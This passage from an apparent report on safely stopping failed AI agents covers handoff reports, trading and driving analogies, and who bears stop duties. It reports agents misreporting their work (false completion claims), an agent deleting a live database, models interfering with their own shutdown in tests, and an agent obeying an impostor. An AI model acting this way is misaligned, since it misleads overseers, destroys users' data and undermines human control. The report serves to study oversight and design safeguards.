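Trading controls benefit from three features of the market. Orders have a standard form, so a program can check their price and size. They pass through a broker or exchange that can block them. A firm's exposure is also measurable in money, so a limit can be a single number. Other tasks have these features to different degrees:

| Agent's task | Standard actions | One gateway | Clear measure of exposure |
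|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds | Yes | Yes, if one program holds the payment key | Yes, the money paid out |
| Add and remove servers | Yes | Usually, the cloud provider | Partly, since cost is clear but the harm from a deletion is not |
| Send emails | Only the format | Yes, if there is one mail provider | No, since one email can do more harm than 1,000 |
| Write and run code | No | Rarely | No |

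The refund agent is a close match. A payment gateway could apply the rule suggested earlier for the agent's monitor, which allows one $40 refund for each customer on the list. It could block any other payment instead of only raising an alarm. But the gateway would not detect that the list was out of date.

Trading limits are a poor match for a coding agent because the damage it can do doesn't depend on the number or size of its actions. Knight lost $460 million through millions of orders, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with one call, so a limit on the number of calls would not have helped.

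Traders can usually close an unwanted position by making the opposite trade, even if they lose money on it. Most software agents have no equivalent remedy when, for example, a customer has already read an email they shouldn't have sent.

A company can make some tasks more like trading by limiting what the agent can do. If the refund agent uses a browser logged in to the payment processor's site, it can change account settings or issue a refund of any size, and no simple program can check every click. If it has only a refund tool that accepts a customer number and an amount, a separate program can check every request and keep a running total. An employee then has to handle unusual cases, such as a customer who wants the money sent to a different account.

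## The report an agent leaves when a human takes over

A person who takes over a stopped agent needs to know what it did, what it left undone, which outcomes are still uncertain and how soon they must act. Similarly, a trader who takes over after someone has used a kill function still has to find out what the firm owns.

### Takeover times in driving

Most research on takeovers is about drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the alert, or from the hazard if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry.

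Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were about a second faster the next time, which suggests that practice helps. Only five of the studies used a real car.

A driver can take over quickly and still do it badly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to more abrupt manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations may cause both the haste and the crashes, so the link does not show that slower drivers would have been safer.

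The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. It calls its version of the request to intervene a "transition demand". The car must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

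The car must also check that someone can take over. It checks for at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

### Why software takeovers take longer

A driver who takes over from an automated car is already in the seat and can see the road, but the employee responsible for an agent may be asleep or in a meeting, and may not notice an alert for hours. The employee then has to work out what happened from the records of the payment processor, the company's database and the mail provider.

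Zhang and colleagues measured the time until the driver first intervened. The equivalent for an agent would be the time until the employee's first click, but an employee who clicks "resume" after three seconds has almost certainly not understood the situation. Reading the refund agent's 121 refund calls in the log would take about 30 minutes at 15 seconds per call, whereas most people can read a 150-word report in under a minute.

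An automatic clean-up gives the employee more time. Someone has to act before 17:00 if the false emails are still in the queue, but once a clean-up program has withdrawn them, the next deadline may be when refund 121's idempotency key expires. If the agent sent the refund request at 14:00 and the processor keeps keys for 24 hours, the key expires at 14:00 the next day.

The employee may miss that deadline too. Zhu and colleagues warn that an operator may not respond in time.

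### Evidence from hospital handoffs

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of each shift, and the incoming doctor has to rely on an account of events they did not see. This makes hospital handoffs a closer comparison than driving. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested a fixed structure called I-PASS, which has five parts:

- Illness severity
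- Patient summary
- Action list
- Situation awareness and contingency plans
- Synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back

The study took place in nine children's hospital training programmes in the United States and Canada. Researchers recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year. They reviewed 10,740 admissions:

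| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from medical care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The small change in non-preventable harm was not statistically significant, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

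The study had no control group, so something else may have changed in the same period. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS was in use, but the doctors who classified them did not. Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant improvement. The programme also included workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the structure itself.

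Later studies are less encouraging. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs and found that after 18 months staff still followed the structure much better than before the intervention, but found no significant change in readmissions or several complications. At another hospital, use of I-PASS had declined after early success. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes an attempt to restore it with a new software tool and more training. Overall compliance rose from 47% to 67%, short of the aim that 90% of handoffs would include every element. Even after the training, the incoming doctor repeated the main points back in only 37% of handoffs.

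The evidence therefore supports a fixed structure, but it comes from communication between people. Software has the advantage that it can block any report with an empty field. It should also require the word "none" where nothing applies, since a blank could mean that nobody checked.

### What the report should contain

A handoff report for a stopped agent needs eight entries, each of which helps to prevent a particular mistake:

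| Entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Goal and authority | Finishing a job that nobody approved |
| Confirmed effects | Doing the same work twice |
| Work not started | Leaving someone out |
| Unknown outcomes | Treating a guess as a fact |
| What is still held or scheduled | Forgetting a lock or a queued message |
| Deadlines | Acting too late |
| Safest next step | Beginning with something irreversible |
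| What must not be repeated | Restarting the whole job |

For the refund agent, the full report could be about 120 words long:

| Refund job | Stopped at 14:01. For Ana Silva, refunds team |
|---|---|
| Goal and authority | Pay $40 each to 200 listed customers. The refunds manager approved this. |
| Confirmed | Refunds 1 to 120, $4,800 (processor's records) |
| Not started | Refunds 122 to 200, $3,160 (harness log) |
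| Unknown | Refund 121, $40. Sent at 14:00, no reply |
| Held or scheduled | None. The lock is free, the session and payment key no longer work, and no emails are queued. |
| Deadline | Refund 121's idempotency key expires at 14:00 tomorrow. |
| Next step | Check that the customer list is current. Then ask the processor about request 121. |
| Do not | Repeat refunds 1 to 120, send 121 with a new key, or reschedule the emails unchecked. |
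| Agent's explanation (unverified) | "The payment processor is down." |

The next step changes nothing, so Silva can take it before she fully understands the failure. She should reply with what she plans to do first, as the incoming doctor does under I-PASS. If she answers "I'll restart the job", someone can stop her before she pays 120 people again.

### False completion claims

Agents often describe their own work inaccurately, so a report written by the agent, though the simplest to produce, may be wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites a 2025 investigation in which an early version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed actions it had never taken. OpenAI attributed these false claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

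Smyth and colleagues measured the problem in twelve models released since then. They asked agents to review sets of files, then compared each final response with a record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports on those incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

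| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Requiring agents to use helper agents increased the number of complete reviews, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

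These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, which they made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers in real conversations, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That figure is a better guide to everyday work, although it covers only coding and some of the claims were minor.

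Many false claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the service, though healthy, was still running the old version. Another passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". When users challenged false claims, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. Someone who takes over hours later may have no reason to challenge the claim, and another agent may simply build on it.

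### Separating the log from the explanation

A separate program should therefore fill in the factual entries from the harness's log and the outside services' records. The model's account should go in its own clearly labeled entry. An account such as "the payment processor is down" can still help Silva decide where to look, but the log shows only that one call received no answer.

An agent should be especially careful when it explains why something failed. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 false or unsupported claims, 25 of which gave a cause that the evidence did not establish. In one case, a helper suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound, but the final report stated that the component carried no sound at all.

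Logs can be wrong too. Joshi recommends recording exactly one reason for the end of each turn and showing every tool call as finished, failed or not run. But his own harness stored a cut-off reply as if it were complete. It passed 11 of the 30 items on his checklist and failed 14, with five untested. Because logs can contain such errors, the refund report takes its confirmed payments from the processor and names the source.

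A second model can check the report the first one wrote. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares a report with the record of the work, using a list of typical errors as a guide. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and about one in eleven of its alarms was mistaken. The same underlying model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find such claims. A company could use the checker for free-text explanations, but it can verify figures such as a count of 120 payments without a model.

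### Resuming after someone has made changes

Suppose Silva pays customers 122 to 130 through the processor's website, then restarts the agent to finish the list. If the agent continues from its old history, it will start at 122 and pay those nine customers again, at a cost of $360. Its idempotency keys will not prevent this, because Silva's payments did not use them. Joshi's harness can rebuild a conversation from its log, but the log does not include what Silva did on the website.

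Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car that has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre may not move off without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. The system then has to pass its self-check and confirm that the driver is available and that conditions are suitable. A stopped agent should also begin a new run and check its surroundings before it acts:

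1. A person confirms that the cause of the failure is gone and authorises the new run.
2. The harness reads the current customer list and all refunds in the processor's records, including those that people made by hand.
3. It compares them with the handoff report. If anything does not match, it asks the person to explain the difference.
4. It makes a new list of unpaid customers and leaves out customer 121 until someone has settled that refund.
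5. It gives the model the new list and marks the old history as out of date.

In this case, the comparison would reveal Silva's nine payments, and the new list would begin at customer 131.

The check catches only changes people made before it ran. If Silva keeps paying customers by hand while the agent runs, she and the agent may pay the same person a few seconds apart. The database lock does not cover the processor's website, so she has to either stop making manual payments before the harness reads the records or make them through the same refund tool as the agent.

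## Who must bring the agent to a safe state

Ana Silva can take over the refund job only because somebody named her before the agent started. Somebody also had to write the clean-up program and give it a credential. For cars, J3016 assigns the fallback to either the user or the driving system. For a software agent, several companies may each control part of the stop, and they may not have agreed on who does what.

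### Where people can stop an agent

Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent. Two of them, the processors and the power supply, are too blunt for one company's refund job. Each of the other four would leave something behind if the agent failed partway through the list:

| What stops | Who usually controls it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | A refund request that the harness has already sent |
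| Access to one tool | Deploying company | Other tools that the harness may try instead |
| The harness's server | Deploying company or cloud platform | A harness that can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | A running harness with calls under way |

None of these halts would take back a payment or withdraw an email from the mail provider's queue.

A complete stop may therefore need several companies to act together, and they may have no duty to do so. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers were all needed to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A company that will need its mail provider's help to stop an agent should have the provider commit to that help in the contract.

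### Six duties and who is left

Bringing the refund agent to a safe state involves six duties. The ability to perform a duty and the authority to do so often belong to different parties, so the table lists them separately:

| Duty | Who is able | Who has the authority | Who is left if that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | A monitor outside the harness | The deploying company, which sets the alarm limits | The platform or payment processor, if it sees unusual activity | A crashed harness cannot report itself |
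| Stop new actions | The harness | The company's engineer on duty, or the user for their own task | The platform, which can shut down the server | The platform does not need the harness to cooperate |
| Revoke access | Whoever issued the credential | The company, as account holder | The outside service, which can block the account | A credential can outlast the program that used it |
| Settle what was begun | A clean-up program | The refunds manager | An employee working with the processor's support staff | The processor's records show what it paid, and the company's show what it owes |
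| Inform whoever takes over | A program separate from the agent | The company | A second named employee | One person may miss a message |
| Restart | The harness | An employee who has confirmed that the cause is gone | Nobody, so the agent stays off | Late refunds do less harm than a second failure |

The table assigns the model no duty, although the model can help by reporting an error or drafting an explanation. In tests, models have interfered with their own shutdown, so the final mechanism for stopping the agent has to be outside the model.

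Settling is the hardest duty to pass to someone else. A cloud platform can shut down a server in seconds, but its staff cannot know whether customer 121 should receive $40. If the refunds manager is away, the company needs a deputy with the same authority.

The harness or platform should also verify the identity and authority of anyone who orders an agent to stop, because the model may believe an impostor. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's.

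Tallam proposes a rule for authority that passes from a person to an agent and on to its helpers. A helper may do only what everyone in the chain before it may also do, and only while those permissions last:

effective authority = manager's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ helper's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". For example, suppose the manager may look up, pay and reclaim refunds, the agent may look up and pay them, and the helper may look up and reclaim them. The helper can then only look up refunds, because the agent has no right to reclaim them. Tallam tested the part of the system that makes these decisions, but not a complete system with a working agent.

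Expiring permissions are useful when an agent fails, but a clean-up program that inherited them would lose its access too. This is another reason to give that program its own credential.

### How far the driving levels carry over

A product resembles a Level 3 car if the user must bring an interrupted task to a safe state, and a Level 4 car if the vendor promises that the agent will reach a safe stopping state without help. A cut-off by the platform resembles the failure mitigation strategy, because it works from outside the failed system and stops the agent at whatever point it has reached.

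The comparison is useful because applying it requires a vendor to specify who has to act. But an agent's fallback is easier to divide than a car's. A harness might block new actions and close its session automatically, but leave the customer to find out what happened to refund 121. It would resemble a Level 4 system when stopping but a Level 3 system when settling the refund. A vendor that advertises a "safe stop" should say which of the six duties the stop covers.

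An agent's maker also controls less of what a safe stop depends on than a car maker does. A car maker can fit spare sensors and backup brakes, but the maker of a harness can't add idempotency keys to someone else's payment service. The harness maker could promise a safe stop only under certain conditions, as car makers do with the operational design domain. For example, it could limit the promise to payment processors that accept idempotency keys and mail providers that allow cancellation.

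### When the named person is absent

Suppose the product's terms make the refunds manager responsible for supervising the agent. She starts it at 13:50 and boards a plane. The agent stops at 14:01, the false emails go out at 17:00, and she lands at 19:00. She is to blame under the terms, but nobody could withdraw the emails.

A Level 3 user must be qualified and receptive to an alert, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available. Similarly, before an agent starts, the harness could require someone to confirm that they will be reachable until the job ends and that they have the access they need. If nobody can confirm this, the agent should run only if it can reach a safe stopping state on its own.

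The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the manager's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can likewise take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Perez cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. The study concluded that people could not perform the checks the policies relied on.

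Courts may not accept this arrangement either. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a German ruling that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". The case concerned published statements, and a court might treat an agent's actions differently. But the defence would be weaker for an agent, because supervising it through 200 payments is much harder than checking a search result.

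The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind the self-driving system in an authorised car responsible for how the system behaves. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

The user-in-charge can lose this immunity by failing to take over after a transition demand. But the car must give them enough time to do so and be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. A licensed operator takes on responsibilities for journeys without a user-in-charge. In 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

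Under a similar rule for agents, the refunds manager would become responsible only after an alert that she could receive and had time to act on. If she didn't respond, the product would still have to leave the refunds in a safe stopping state.

### What AI laws require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that stops them in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build in this procedure. The company using the system must assign someone to oversee it and, under Article 26(5), must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system may present a risk.

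These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The refund agent would probably never fall under them, because the Act's high-risk category is limited to uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

The Act does not define "safe state" and, as Perez points out, gives no public authority the power to order anyone to use the stop button. The duty to provide a stop can also move to a company less able to provide one, because a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. The original provider must give the new provider reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the new provider can show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

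Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system that is already running. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must act to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension. None of the forty requires a coordinated halt in several places at once.

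The low count is partly due to what Perez included. Thirteen of the forty instruments are US state laws on companion chatbots, and others are voluntary standards or company policies that could not bind anyone else. The absence of rules for coordinated stops is a stronger finding because it does not depend on the size of the sample.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez also studied what happened when AI systems caused harm, using 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening.

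Where something did stop it, the cause was usually an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

The 80% figure does not measure how often stop buttons fail, because stops that prevent harm may never reach the database and many harms end before anyone could respond. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall hit a child and kept going. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already over.

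Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents separately. Their codes matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had set in advance. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases in which the codes matched, and changed the coding in five of them.

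His conclusions about what was missing rest on these less reliable judgements. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. The other 632 lacked a necessary element, which was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

The pattern reversed for systems that acted with little supervision. Of the 35 such cases in which something was missing, 30 lacked the technical means to stop. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the record offers little evidence about agents like the one issuing refunds. Still, it suggests that giving someone authority is of limited use unless developers also build a working stop.

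### What agent products provide

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously but had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have had undocumented controls, and companies may have added others since.

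Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. As with a shared payment key, staff may hesitate to use a stop that also switches off agents that are working properly. A product with a documented stop button may still be unable to release a lock or settle a payment.

Platforms for building agents generally left safeguards to their customers. Staufer and colleagues note that neither the platform nor the customer has complete information. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, the platform cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

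The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, divides the work differently. Its companion report on agents recommends that developers build stop controls outside the agent's reasoning and that deployers decide when to use them. Whoever controls the execution environment must also reverse the agent's effects when necessary. This may be "the deployer, the platform provider, or both".

If the company runs the refund agent on its own server, this rule clearly gives the duty to the company. If a platform hosts the harness, the platform may share the duty, even though it does not know which refunds were correct. Neither controls the payment processor, so they can only ask it to reverse a payment. The consensus is non-binding guidance, and it leaves for future work how to retire an agent safely, including revoking its credentials and ending its background tasks.

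Providers' terms tend to put more of the risk on the customer. The AI Downside's blog post *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) says that these terms usually supply the service "as is" and cap the provider's liability, and cites Anthropic's as an example. If a contract capped liability at $500 and a faulty restart repeated the first 120 refunds, the company could recover at most $500 of the $4,800 from the provider. Such a clause helps decide who pays, but it does not make anyone responsible for closing the administrator session.

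### Who should carry the duty

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the legal question as wide open. The duty to bring an agent to a safe state could fall on whoever controls the execution environment, as the Singapore Consensus does with the duty to reverse an agent's effects. That party can act quickly and without the agent's cooperation, and a duty is pointless if its holder can't perform it. But a cloud platform may run thousands of agents for businesses it knows nothing about. If it had to reverse their effects, it might undo correct work or refuse to host agents that handle money.

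The deploying organisation has a better idea of what the agent was supposed to do. It also chose to use the agent, set its permissions and stood to benefit from it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

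That principle may not identify a single party. In the PocketOS deletion, the founder had created the access token, Cursor had built the agent, and Railway had given the token wider powers than the founder realised. Putting the whole duty on PocketOS would have given Cursor and Railway less reason to fix their parts.

The case for making the user responsible is strongest when the user ignored an alert or gave the agent more access than it needed. It is weak when the user is an employee who only typed in a task and cannot revoke a credential. There is little to dispute when a programmer runs a coding agent on their own laptop, because the programmer chose the task, deployed the agent and controls the machine.

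Before the refund agent starts the job, the company should have to make sure that every duty has an owner and a backup, because it set the agent's permissions and owes customers their money whoever operates the agent. The platform and payment processor should have to provide the controls that only they can operate, much as Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to control the checks on their clients' orders. Perez similarly proposes that everyone who controls a place where an agent can be stopped should have to keep a working stop there and follow a shared plan agreed before deployment.

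The plan also has to cover what the platform may do if it notices a problem and nobody at the company answers. Pausing the refund agent does little harm, so the company could let the platform do that at any time. It should let the platform pause the agent that adds servers to an online shop only if the shop's fixed rule is ready to take over.
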